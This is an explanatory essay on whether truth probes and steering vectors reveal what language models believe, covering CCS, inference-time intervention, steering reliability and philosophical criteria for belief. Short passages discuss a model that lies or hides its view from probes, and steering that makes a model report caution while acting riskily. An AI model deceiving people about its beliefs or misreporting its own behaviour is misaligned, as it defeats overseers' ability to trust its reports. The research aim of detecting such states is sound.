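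Late in the game, OthelloGPT seems to use more than one method at once to find legal moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the model first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find legal moves. This is probably too simple, because from about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. A simpler method may be enough when few squares are empty. But editing the board representation still changed the predictions in these late positions, which suggests that the model was using the board as well.

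Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting our own categories onto a network. They imagine a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared, which is the quantity in Newton's law of gravity. Similarly, if a linear probe for "true" fails, the model may represent a closely related property that we have not thought to label. Even a successful probe may be reading a property that coincides with truth only on the statements we chose.

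### Searching for truth without labels

All these probes learn from labels, so researchers have to know the right answers in advance. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them by using a logical property of truth: a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The activations for the two texts differ in an obvious way, because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation and do the same for "No". A linear probe then gives each text a probability p of being true, and training minimises the average of

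[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could minimize that term by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term rewards confidence.

| p(yes) | p(no) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The loss does not determine which side means "true", so Burns and colleagues chose whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In one test, the prompt began with several wrongly answered questions. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS on the same model stayed at about 83%. CCS seemed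 to detect information about what was true inside the model even when the model's answers got worse.

Burns and colleagues thought that few features other than truth would be so consistent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can be. Let h be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 if it has an odd number, and define a probe by

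p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h

"Are cats birds?" has 12 letters, so the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0. The two add up to 1 and the smaller is 0, so the loss is zero, as it is for every other question. A second theorem, which uses a slightly corrected version of the loss, shows that any probe can be turned into one that gives arbitrary answers with the same loss.

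The theorems don't show that a linear probe could compute such a feature from real activations, or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues point out that both depend on the prompt, the model and the training procedure, none of which guarantees truth. So they tested what CCS finds in practice, mainly on DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla.

In the first experiment, each prompt asked whether a film review was positive or negative, and the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end. CCS classified most reviews correctly with the ordinary prompts, but its accuracy fell to chance when the extra words were added. Many runs, depending on the probe's random starting values, instead sorted the prompts perfectly by which word they ended with.

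To get a low loss, the probe has to separate texts where "Banana" follows "positive" or "Shed" follows "negative" from texts with the other two combinations. A probe that detected only "Banana" would not have a low loss, because it would give both texts in a pair the same probability. "Mine" in Othello is a similar combination, of a disc's colour and whose turn it is. Models evidently represent some such combinations linearly even when they have no obvious use.

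The second experiment replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and stated at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did badly on the review's actual sentiment. With T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, this happened only when Alice repeated her view several times. Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probes may have detected only whether Alice's word, "positive" or "negative", matched the one at the end of the text, rather than her opinion.

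That explanation is less convincing for the third experiment, in which Alice never gives an opinion on the text in question. The prompt shows her labelling texts by topic, correctly except for those about companies, which she always gets wrong because she dislikes capitalism. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting values, yet on new texts about companies almost half of them gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, while remaining accurate on other topics.

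Farquhar and colleagues also compared CCS with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the data vary most and ignores consistency. The two methods agreed more often than expected from their accuracies. This suggests that CCS finds whatever differs most prominently between the paired texts. On Burns and colleagues' datasets, that was usually whether the answer was correct, which would explain their results without any special role for logical consistency.

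Later work has run into the same difficulty. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to repair CCS by grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately, so that a distracting feature stands out less. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced another method that needs no labels and tested it on a deliberately impossible task, picking the better of two poems when "better" secretly meant that the poem mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) lists features more prominent than truth among the main challenges for such methods.

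Researchers could add more conditions, such as requiring that a statement be no more probable than anything it implies. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because the beliefs of a simulated character can satisfy the same conditions. Burns had suggested that only a few features would look like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect a great many, since predicting internet text requires keeping track of what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Labels would exclude some of these features, but they record what the researchers know, and there is no established procedure for labelling what a model knows.

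## What steering shows about whether a direction is used

Even a probe that detects truth itself, and not some accident of wording, may read information that plays no part in the model's output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, described a tiny network in which this is easy to see. It turns an input x into three hidden numbers,

h = (x, 0, x)

and computes its output from them:

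output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Suppose the first and third numbers in a network's activations both always equal x, which is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. A positive output means the answer "true". A linear probe on the first number classifies every statement correctly, but the network multiplies that number by zero, so changing it would not change any answer. The output depends on the third number. Probing can't show which of the two the network uses, because they are always equal. To find out, we have to change them.

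### Adding, removing and swapping

Besides steering (adding a vector) and ablation (removing a component), researchers can replace one component of an activation a with the same component of b, the activation from a different text. As before, v is the steering vector and u is a direction of length one.

| Intervention | New activation | What a change in the output suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | a + αv | More of this component is enough to change the output |
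| Removing | a − (a·u)u | The output depended on this component |
| Swapping | a + (b·u − a·u)u | The output follows the value of this component |

In the tiny network, a false statement gives (−1, 0, −1). Adding 2 to the third number, or replacing it with the third number from a true statement, changes the answer to "true". Removing the third number makes the output 0 for every statement, so the network no longer distinguishes true from false. The same three operations on the first number don't change the answer.

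Adding or removing a direction can produce activations that never occur normally. Suppose true statements score 10 along a direction and false ones score 8. Removing the direction sets both scores to 0, and the later layers may then fail for reasons unrelated to truth. One remedy is mean ablation, which sets both scores to the average, 9. Swapping in the score from another text avoids part of the problem because real text produced that score, but its combination with the rest of the activation may still be unusual.

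Since almost any large push changes a model's output somehow, researchers also need to compare the effect with that of random directions.

### Sentiment, a bridge and truthful answers

Tigges and colleagues used all three interventions on sentiment. For the ablation, they took review phrases that the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the sentiment direction from every token at every layer lowered accuracy to 62%, which is the 76% loss reported earlier, measured relative to the 50% expected from guessing. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, although a comma expresses no sentiment. The model apparently stores the sentiment of the preceding words at commas and uses it later.

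Each swap, run in a smaller Pythia model, paired a positive text with a negative one and exchanged only their scores along the sentiment direction. The table gives the share of predictions that flipped at the best layer for each method.

| How they found the direction | Template film reviews | Real review phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the most effective swap | 100% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
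| Difference of means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Random direction | 0% | 0.6% |

All the sentiment directions did far better than a random one. The method in the first row, distributed alignment search, looks for the direction that changes the output most when swapped. Tigges and colleagues warn that it may overfit or produce unnatural activations, and they included the simpler methods as a check.

The most famous steering result comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, each with its own direction. One feature responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and also to images of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the researchers fixed this feature's activation at ten times its normal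 maximum and asked the model about its physical form, Anthropic reported that it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge".

Other features in the same study had more specific effects. One responded to many kinds of programming error, such as misspelled variables and division by zero. Raising it made the model invent an error message for correct code, while lowering it made the model predict the output that faulty code would have produced without the fault. Another feature responded to functions that add numbers. Raising it made the model answer 3 for a function that multiplies 1 by 2 and explain that the function returned the sum. A preference for certain words would not easily explain this answer, because the model's whole explanation is consistent with addition.

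But these experiments used values well above any the features normally reach. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the bridge feature is also weakly active on many texts that Anthropic's ratings show are unrelated to the bridge. The steering result therefore supports the label at very high values but is weak evidence of what the feature does at ordinary ones. Anthropic later described these tests as qualitative and asked whether steering would also work reliably on quantitative evaluations. Anthropic's *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering* describes one failure, in which the model drifted from its original answer to gender in nursing, and then to gender in teaching, as the steering strength increased.

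The third result is closest to truth. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The attention part of each layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Li and colleagues trained a probe on each head of LLaMA-7B to distinguish true answers from false ones, and picked the heads with the most accurate probes. As the model wrote each token of an answer, they changed the output x of every chosen head to

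x + ασθ

where θ is the truthful direction for that head, σ is the standard deviation of its activations along θ, and α sets the strength. The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so that a model can't do well by always declining to answer.

| Direction added to LLaMA-7B | Truthful × informative |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5% |
| Random | 31.2% |
| CCS, the search without labels | 33.4% |
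| Logistic regression | 34.8% |
| Difference of means | 42.3% |

For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. The vectors from TruthfulQA also helped a little on other tests, such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, where accuracy rose from 35.7% to 40.2%. The difference of means influenced the output more than the logistic-regression direction, as in Marks and Tegmark's experiments on truth directions.

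Steering has also had strong effects in newer models. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) built vectors from models' own choices in two games of risk, by contrasting positions where a model would take more risk with positions where it would take less. They tested two ways of building these vectors on four models and both games. Steering changed how much risk the model took in all 16 combinations, and the median effect was 42 times the standard deviation of the effects of random directions.

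### Steering that goes the wrong way

A steering vector can have a good average effect and still fail on many inputs. If it moves 60 inputs two points in the intended direction and 40 inputs one point in the opposite direction, the average effect is +0.8 points.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, therefore measured the effect of steering on individual inputs. They tested two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, on 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about a model's personality or preferences. Each question had one answer that showed a certain behaviour and one that did not. They added the difference-of-means vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured how much the model favoured the answer that showed the behaviour. Steerability is the slope of a line fitted to these seven values. In several datasets,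 the slope was negative for almost half of the inputs, which means the vector made the behaviour less likely for those inputs.

Some of this variation came from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues had balanced the training data so that the target answer was A as often as B, and "Yes" as often as "No". Even so, some behaviours were much easier to steer when the target answer was A, and others when it was B. On many datasets, steering also worked better towards "Yes" than towards "No". The vectors transferred fairly well to prompts with different instructions, but their effects were usually weaker.

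In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025 thesis, released more widely in 2026), Braun looked for the cause of unreliable steering in the geometry of the activations. On 36 of these datasets, steering Llama-2-7B-Chat moved about a third of the inputs the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Two measurements on the training data predicted which datasets would be difficult to steer.

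The first is directional agreement. Each training question gives one difference between the activations for its two answers, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Agreement is the average cosine similarity between the differences and the steering vector. In the earlier toy example with cities and chemical elements, every shift from false to true was 45 degrees away from the average, so the agreement was 0.71. Agreement would be 1 if all the shifts were parallel.

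The second is how well the two groups separate along the steering vector:

d′ = |mean of group 1 − mean of group 2| / √(average of the two variances)

In the first table of cities, true and false statements have average scores 6 apart along the difference of means, and the scores in each group have a variance of 2.5, so d′ = 6/√2.5, or about 3.8. d′ would be lower if the means were the same but the scores were more scattered.

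Higher values of each measurement were associated with larger steering effects and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents a behaviour. The evidence is a correlation in one model, but it fits the subspace claim, which requires parallel shifts. Braun also made vectors for the same behaviour from seven kinds of training prompt. Their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet they worked about equally well on average. So an effective steering vector is not necessarily the model's only direction for a concept, since a nearly perpendicular one may work too.

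Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, distinguish two reasons why a direction may fail in a new context. It may have picked up something that merely accompanied the concept in training, or the model may encode the concept differently in the two contexts. They fit one direction shared by all contexts and a perpendicular correction for each:

score = w₀·a + w_z·a + b

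where w₀ is the shared direction and w_z is the correction for context z. On grammatical number, harmful requests and toxicity, this gave more accurate readings than standard probes when the link between context and label changed, and it still worked for steering. If a vector fails in a new context, then, the model may still be using the concept there in a somewhat different form.

Further training can also change a direction. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared a small Qwen3 model before and after reinforcement learning. In each version, a direction separated reasoning problems from factual questions with an AUROC of 1.00, but the two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.45. Nabi ran no interventions, and a classifier given only the words scored 0.99, so we don't know what either direction does. Still, a steering result for one version of a model may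 not hold for the next.

Steering often controls a model less well than a prompt does. When Li and colleagues limited both methods to 5% of the TruthfulQA questions, a prompt with worked examples brought LLaMA-7B to 49.5% and steering brought it to 43.5%. The two together reached 51.4%. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested many concepts in two Gemma 2 models for their benchmark, *AxBench*, and also found that prompting steered the models better than any method that edited activations. The difference of means was still among the best methods for detecting concepts. This ranking matters more for controlling a model than for deciding whether the model uses a direction. A direction can contribute modestly to an answer, and a prompt can affect many other parts of the computation at once.

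### Success through an unused pathway

An intervention can also change the output through a direction the network doesn't otherwise use. In the tiny network from the start of this section, the second hidden number is always 0, but the output formula multiplies it by 2. This is a dormant pathway, which would affect the output only if something made that number nonzero.

Take the direction u = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the unused first number with the dormant second one. A false statement gives (−1, 0, −1) and a true one gives (1, 0, 1), so their scores along u are −0.71 and 0.71. Swapping in the score of the true statement adds 1.41 × u = (1, 1, 0) to the activation of the false one:

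(−1, 0, −1) + (1, 1, 0) = (0, 1, −1)

The output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1, the same as for a true statement. The swap is a complete success by the usual standard, and a probe along u would also classify every statement correctly, even though the network never uses this direction. The first number carries information about truth but doesn't affect the output, while the second affects the output but normally carries no information. The swap moves information about truth from the first number into the second, which doesn't happen when the network runs normally.

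Ablation would not expose the mistake. Removing u from the true statement gives (0.5, −0.5, 1), with an output of −1 + 1 = 0. The false statement also gives 0, so the network seems to have depended on u. Testing the parts of the direction separately does expose the mistake. Swapping only the first number changes nothing because the network ignores it, and swapping only the second changes nothing because it is 0 for both statements. Swapping only the third changes the answer.

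The risk depends on how researchers find the direction. The difference of means in this network is (2, 0, 2), which leaves out the second number because that number never differs between true and false statements. A search for the most effective swap could easily include it. Such a search produced the top row of the sentiment table, where 53.5% of the predictions on real phrases flipped, compared with 17.4% for the difference of means. The search may have found a better sentiment direction, but 17.4% is the safer estimate of how much the model normally relies on such a direction.

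### Changing the answer but not the judgement

Suppose a vector makes a model answer "true" to "London is in Poland." The vector may have changed how the model classifies the statement, or it may have made the model more likely to agree or to produce the word "true". We can separate these possibilities by asking whether the statement is false. If the vector changed the classification, the model should answer "no", but if it made the model more likely to agree, the model should answer "yes". Tan and colleagues found a bias towards "Yes", which makes this check especially important.

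The TruthfulQA results raise a similar doubt. An answer such as "I have no comment" counts as truthful, and Li and colleagues found that the model gave more of these as steering got stronger. In the comparison using 5% of the questions, steering raised the share of truthful answers from 31.6% to 49.1%. Dividing the combined scores by these figures shows that the share of informative answers fell from about 97% to 89%. Evasive answers could therefore explain up to about half of the gain.

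Another part of the test gives the model a fixed list of answers and checks whether it assigns the highest probability to a true one. Steering barely changed accuracy on this part, from 25.7% to 25.9%. If steering had made the model better at identifying true answers, we would expect a larger improvement. Steering may have mainly changed the kind of answer the model wrote, for instance by making it more cautious. However, with more training questions the same measure rose from 25.7% to 28.8%, and for Vicuna, another model based on LLaMA, it rose from 33.3% to 38.9%. So a change of style probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

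### Removing everything a probe can find

Amnesic probing approaches the question from the other side. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing a property from the activations and checking whether the model gets worse at its task. Removing one direction is often not enough. In the tiny network, if we delete the first number, a new probe can still read x from the third. So the method trains a probe, removes its direction, trains another on what is left, and continues until no linear probe does better than guessing. If q₁, q₂ and so on are perpendicular directions of length one that span everything removed, the new activation is

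a′ = a − (a·q₁)q₁ − (a·q₂)q₂ − …

Deleting many directions can damage a model's performance whatever they represent, so researchers also delete the same number of random directions for comparison. If deleting a property's directions does no more damage than deleting random ones, the model probably did not rely on the property in linear form. Elazar and colleagues applied this method to BERT, a language model from 2018, for properties such as parts of speech. They found that how accurately a probe could read a property did not predict how much deleting it hurt the model's performance.

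A drop in performance is harder to interpret, because the deleted directions may also carry other information. Kocielnik and colleagues ran into this problem when they removed twelve directions for features such as quantities and answer formats while their models filled in questionnaires. The steering effects almost disappeared, but not when they removed twelve random directions instead. Removing the original twelve also changed the models' answers without any steering, so it may have disrupted the models' ability to answer in general.

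### What a model reports and what it does

Kocielnik and colleagues mainly tested whether one vector would change both what a model reports about itself and how it behaves. They measured behaviour with two games, in which a player turns over cards or inflates a balloon to increase a reward, at the risk of losing it. They measured self-report with a general personality questionnaire and one about willingness to take risks. The models were versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Ministral 3 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers added the same vectors at the same strengths in the games and the questionnaires, which they ran in separate conversations so that neither could influence the other.

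The table gives median effects in units of the standard deviation for random directions. An effect had to exceed 3.5 to count.

| Source of the vector | Behaviour | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own choices in the games | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| General personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| Instructions to take risks in a game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |

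Vectors from descriptions of people made the models describe themselves as risk-takers but didn't change how they played. Vectors from the models' own choices changed how they played but not how they described themselves. Only the vectors from instructions changed both, and much of their effect on behaviour came from wording such as "Flip as many cards as possible". When Kocielnik and colleagues removed the twelve directions for quantities and similar cues, the instruction vectors kept 32% of their effect on behaviour, compared with 74% for the vectors from the models' own choices.

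The directions for behaviour and self-report were almost perpendicular. Removing the self-report directions from the behaviour vectors preserved more than 90% of their effect. The researchers could also combine the two kinds:

v = (1 − β)B + sβS, rescaled to length one

Here B is a behaviour vector, S is a self-report vector, β sets the mix, and s is 1 or −1. With s = 1, reports and behaviour moved together in 91% of cases. With s = −1, they moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases, so a model could report more caution while taking more risk.

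The two kinds of information have separate directions, but later layers may still process them together. The steering effects shrank much more when the researchers removed directions from the models' activations at every layer than when they removed them only from the vectors. The behaviour vectors kept only 7% of their effect in the game they did not come from, so they hardly represent a general preference for risk.

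A vector might likewise change a model's answers to questions about a fact without changing how the model uses that fact in other tasks. For example, a steered model might answer that London is in Poland but still suggest paying for a London hotel in pounds. This may be less likely for facts than for attitudes to risk, because a model that used different locations for London in different tasks would often predict text badly. Kocielnik and colleagues tested only risk-taking, in single decisions by mid-sized models, so their results don't show whether it happens with facts. A steering experiment on belief should therefore also include tasks that depend on the fact without asking about it.

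## What would make an internal state a belief

A direction might not show what a model believes even if it separates true statements from false ones, predicts truth much better than their wording does, and changes the model's answers when researchers steer along it. This is because an internal state can carry information about the world, or even track truth, without being a belief.

An internal state functions as a belief only if the system relies on it as an account of how things are, for example when it draws conclusions or chooses what to do. Carrying information is not enough. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of tracks in the snow, which can teach us about the local wildlife even though the snow doesn't know anything about it. Someone could even train an accurate probe on the tracks to predict whether a deer had passed. Tracking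 truth is more demanding, since the state has to differ between true and false statements on many subjects, but it is not enough either. A printed list that marks a thousand statements as true or false tracks truth in this sense, but the list doesn't use the marks to draw conclusions or choose what to do.

Most datasets can't even show that a state tracks truth, because other properties coincide with truth in them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) mentions "true and easily verifiable online" and "true and believed by most Westerners". The table shows how a statement can have some of these properties without others, assuming for illustration that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even.

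| Statement | True | True and easily verified online | Widely accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Spain | No | No | No |
| Goldfish remember things for only a few seconds | No | No | Yes |
| The Milky Way has an even number of stars | Yes | No | No |

On a dataset made up of statements like the two about Paris, a probe for any of these properties would get a perfect score.

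*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses statements that separate truth from past acceptance, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", which is false but was widely believed in Darwin's time. A truth probe scored the statements on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. In a version of Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned to play historical figures, the formerly accepted falsehoods averaged 0.43, while statements that were accepted then and are still true averaged 0.86. The falsehoods had averaged about 0.38 before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning raised their score by only 0.05. The probe therefore detects more than past acceptance, but it scores these falsehoods higher than ordinary ones. It may partly detect how often texts assert a statement, or the model may be less certain that these statements are false.

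### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a representation is belief-like to the extent that it meets four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means that a probe mostly gives correct answers on statements about which the model should have true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that beliefs are worth attributing to a model only if they help explain its success, and that true beliefs do this better than false ones. The philosopher Donald Davidson similarly held that we can make sense of someone's beliefs only if we first assume that most of them are true. A probe that did no better than chance on the capitals of large countries would fail this criterion. An early truth probe did fail it when the test included negated statements.

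But researchers can test accuracy only on settled facts, which are both true and widely accepted. They can't test it on "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", although a model's belief about that would be more interesting to know than its belief about Paris.

Coherence means a probe's outputs are consistent with one another. If it gives "Seven is larger than two" a probability of 0.9, it should give "Two is smaller than seven" about 0.9 and "Seven is not larger than two" about 0.1. The probe should also work on combined statements, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". If it gave 0.9 to one wording and 0.3 to another with the same meaning, we couldn't say what the model believed.

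There is also a mathematical argument for coherence, which Hofweber and colleagues apply to language models. Suppose a model's degree of belief is 0.6 both in a statement and in its negation. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared distances from the truth, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. If the statement is true, the score is

(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.52

and if it is false, the score is also 0.52. Believing each to degree 0.5 gives 0.50 in both cases, which is better whatever the facts are. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that any degrees of belief that break the laws of probability have a coherent alternative that is more accurate in every case. Real models are rarely so tidy. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found little exact coherence in their representations, and treats coherence as a standard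 from which to measure departures.

An advantage of coherence is that we can test it without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the probabilities of the two must add up to 1. A probe for "true and easily verified online" would fail this test because it would give both possibilities a low score. A probe for the share of people who accept a statement is harder to rule out. If 70% of people accept a statement and the rest accept its negation, the shares add up to 1, and if each person's opinions are coherent, the shares obey all the laws of probability. Contrast-consistent search had the same problem with features other than truth.

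Uniformity means that the same decoding method works for every subject. This matters because we most need a truth probe where we don't know the answers, and we have little reason to trust it there unless one direction has worked across many subjects where we do. If the direction for statements about cities pointed the opposite way for statements about plants, we would have to know which version applied before we could read anything. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, but it would have no single representation of them. They also allow the standard to change with the tools, so if the truth of more complex sentences reliably appeared at later layers, a method that picked the layer by complexity could count as uniform. Uniformity alone does not single out truth, because a direction for "widely accepted" could work just as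 well for plants as for cities.

Use means that the model relies on the representation as it would on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If the model uses its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry", pushing that representation towards false should make it recommend the newspaper. A number that predicts truth but that the network multiplies by zero would fail this test. Use alone does not make a representation a belief, because models also use representations of sentiment and grammatical number. Use is also hard to test, because what a model does with a belief depends on its aims. A model trying to deceive someone relies on accurate representations as much as an honest one does, but it will give a different answer.

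The four criteria together exclude far more than any one of them alone. Still, a direction for "widely accepted" could pass all four if the accuracy tests contained only settled facts. The tests therefore need statements like the one about goldfish, for which truth differs from properties such as wide acceptance. Even a probe that passed would score only the statements researchers gave it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a much more ambitious goal, a "thought logging" system that would list as many of an AI system's beliefs, desires and similar attitudes as possible over time.

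### Belief as a state that should be true

Hofweber and colleagues think that a belief also needs the right standard of correctness, meaning that being true must be part of what the state is supposed to do. If I believe that I am the head chef of a French restaurant, I have made a mistake simply because it is false, whereas I can imagine it without making one.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model with only ordinary pre-training doesn't meet this condition, even if it contains an accurate picture of the world. Training shaped its internal states to predict text, so a state does what it is supposed to do if it improves the predictions. If a simpler but false picture of the world predicted the text better, it would not be wrong by this standard. Truth could become part of the standard if people rewarded the model for truthful answers, connected it to a camera, or trained it on text chosen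 for being true. They admit that some of these links to truth are indirect, since people reward the answers they believe to be true.

Herrmann and Levinstein answer a similar argument by saying that a system can track truth as a means to something else. Evolution favoured humans who reproduced, and humans still ended up tracking the truth in many areas.

Researchers disagree about whether a state counts as a belief because of what it does now or how it came about. According to Hofweber and colleagues, it matters whether developers chose the training text because it was true or it just happened to be true. But the same text could produce identical weights and activations in both cases. On this view, only one of the two models might then have beliefs, and no probe could distinguish them. The two models would also behave identically, so this difference doesn't help predict or check what a model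 will do. Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria are more useful for that.

Hofweber and colleagues also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes something. We ask "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the answers that agree (A) and all those that disagree (D):

degree of belief in p = A / (A + D)

If "yes" and similar answers have a total probability of 0.6, "no" and similar answers 0.2, and evasive answers the remaining 0.2, the degree of belief is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. This formula measures only what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief. It doesn't work for a model that lies, the case in which a truth probe would be most useful.

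### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

Some philosophers think we can attribute beliefs without identifying an internal state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) contrasts representationalism, which locates beliefs in internal representations, with dispositionalism, which holds that believing something means being disposed to act and react in certain ways. Its example is Rudolfo, an alien who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, even if we know almost nothing about what happens inside his head.

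Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, defends a version of dispositionalism in which the dispositions include conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised. Because it is unclear whether AI systems have experiences, he suggests the term "belief*" for the same pattern of dispositions without the experiences. A language model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if, among other things, it consistently gives this answer when asked and often uses it to answer other questions where it is relevant. Under theories that leave out experience, quite a wide range of things have beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that language agents have beliefs under all the viable ones, and notes that even thermometers might have them under some versions.

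The right pattern of behaviour could come from a single direction, from many separate circuits, or from a different mechanism for each kind of question. So if dispositionalism is correct, failing to find a truth direction would not show that a model has no beliefs. Finding one would reveal part of what produces the pattern.

Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested for the pattern directly in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*. They asked models about sets of statements such as "Birds have wings", "A blackbird is a bird" and "Blackbirds have wings", and counted a model's beliefs as coherent if it accepted the last statement whenever it accepted the first two. They found that models could be fairly consistent, but acknowledged that question-answering gives only a narrow view of belief.

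Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested much more varied behaviour. In one of their three settings, models read a patient's data and answered 16 questions about chronic kidney disease. Three asked how likely the disease was, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. Smolin and Wilder then inferred a single degree of belief, z, from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For yes-or-no decisions they assumed

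log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z

where β is positive, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The other settings were the party game Werewolf, where players have to work out who the werewolf is, and predicting the results of social science experiments.

For the most capable models in the study, z ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, and adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions. Weaker models were much less predictable, and they often needed a higher probability to answer "yes" when the same decision was presented as a bet. In the best models, one answer about probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance that z achieved with all the other answers.

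This is good evidence that capable models have something like belief* in one-off decisions. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether any particular internal state corresponds to z. They also found that a model's view can change as it reasons. In two models, about half the variation in the probabilities a model stated for the same case depended on the reasoning it had written beforehand. A probe that reads the activations before the reasoning could therefore miss the belief the model ends up with.

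The usual objection to dispositionalism is that the same belief can lead to very different behaviour. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if they want to stay dry, and a Muscovite in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges were wrong might never have said so. Dispositionalists can answer that the dispositions hold only when nothing interferes, and that the Muscovite would have spoken up if it had been safe. But to apply this answer to a model that hides its view, researchers would have to create a situation in which the model stops hiding it. A probe could provide evidence of the view before then, if its readings have predicted behaviour in other cases.

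A belief should also persist through some challenge. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports a test in which researchers told models that they had been fine-tuned on false facts. This lowered the truth-probe scores of false claims given in a prompt more than those of false claims learned through fine-tuning.

### Sentences about the probe itself

Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, argues that no probe can match truth exactly, however well someone builds it. Consider this sentence:

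"The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE."

No probe can correctly score the sentence "This probe scores this sentence as false." If the probe scores it as true, the sentence describes the score incorrectly, so it is false. If the probe scores it as false, the description is correct, so the sentence is true. The logician Alfred Tarski used the same kind of construction to prove that a sufficiently expressive language cannot contain a complete definition of truth for its own sentences.

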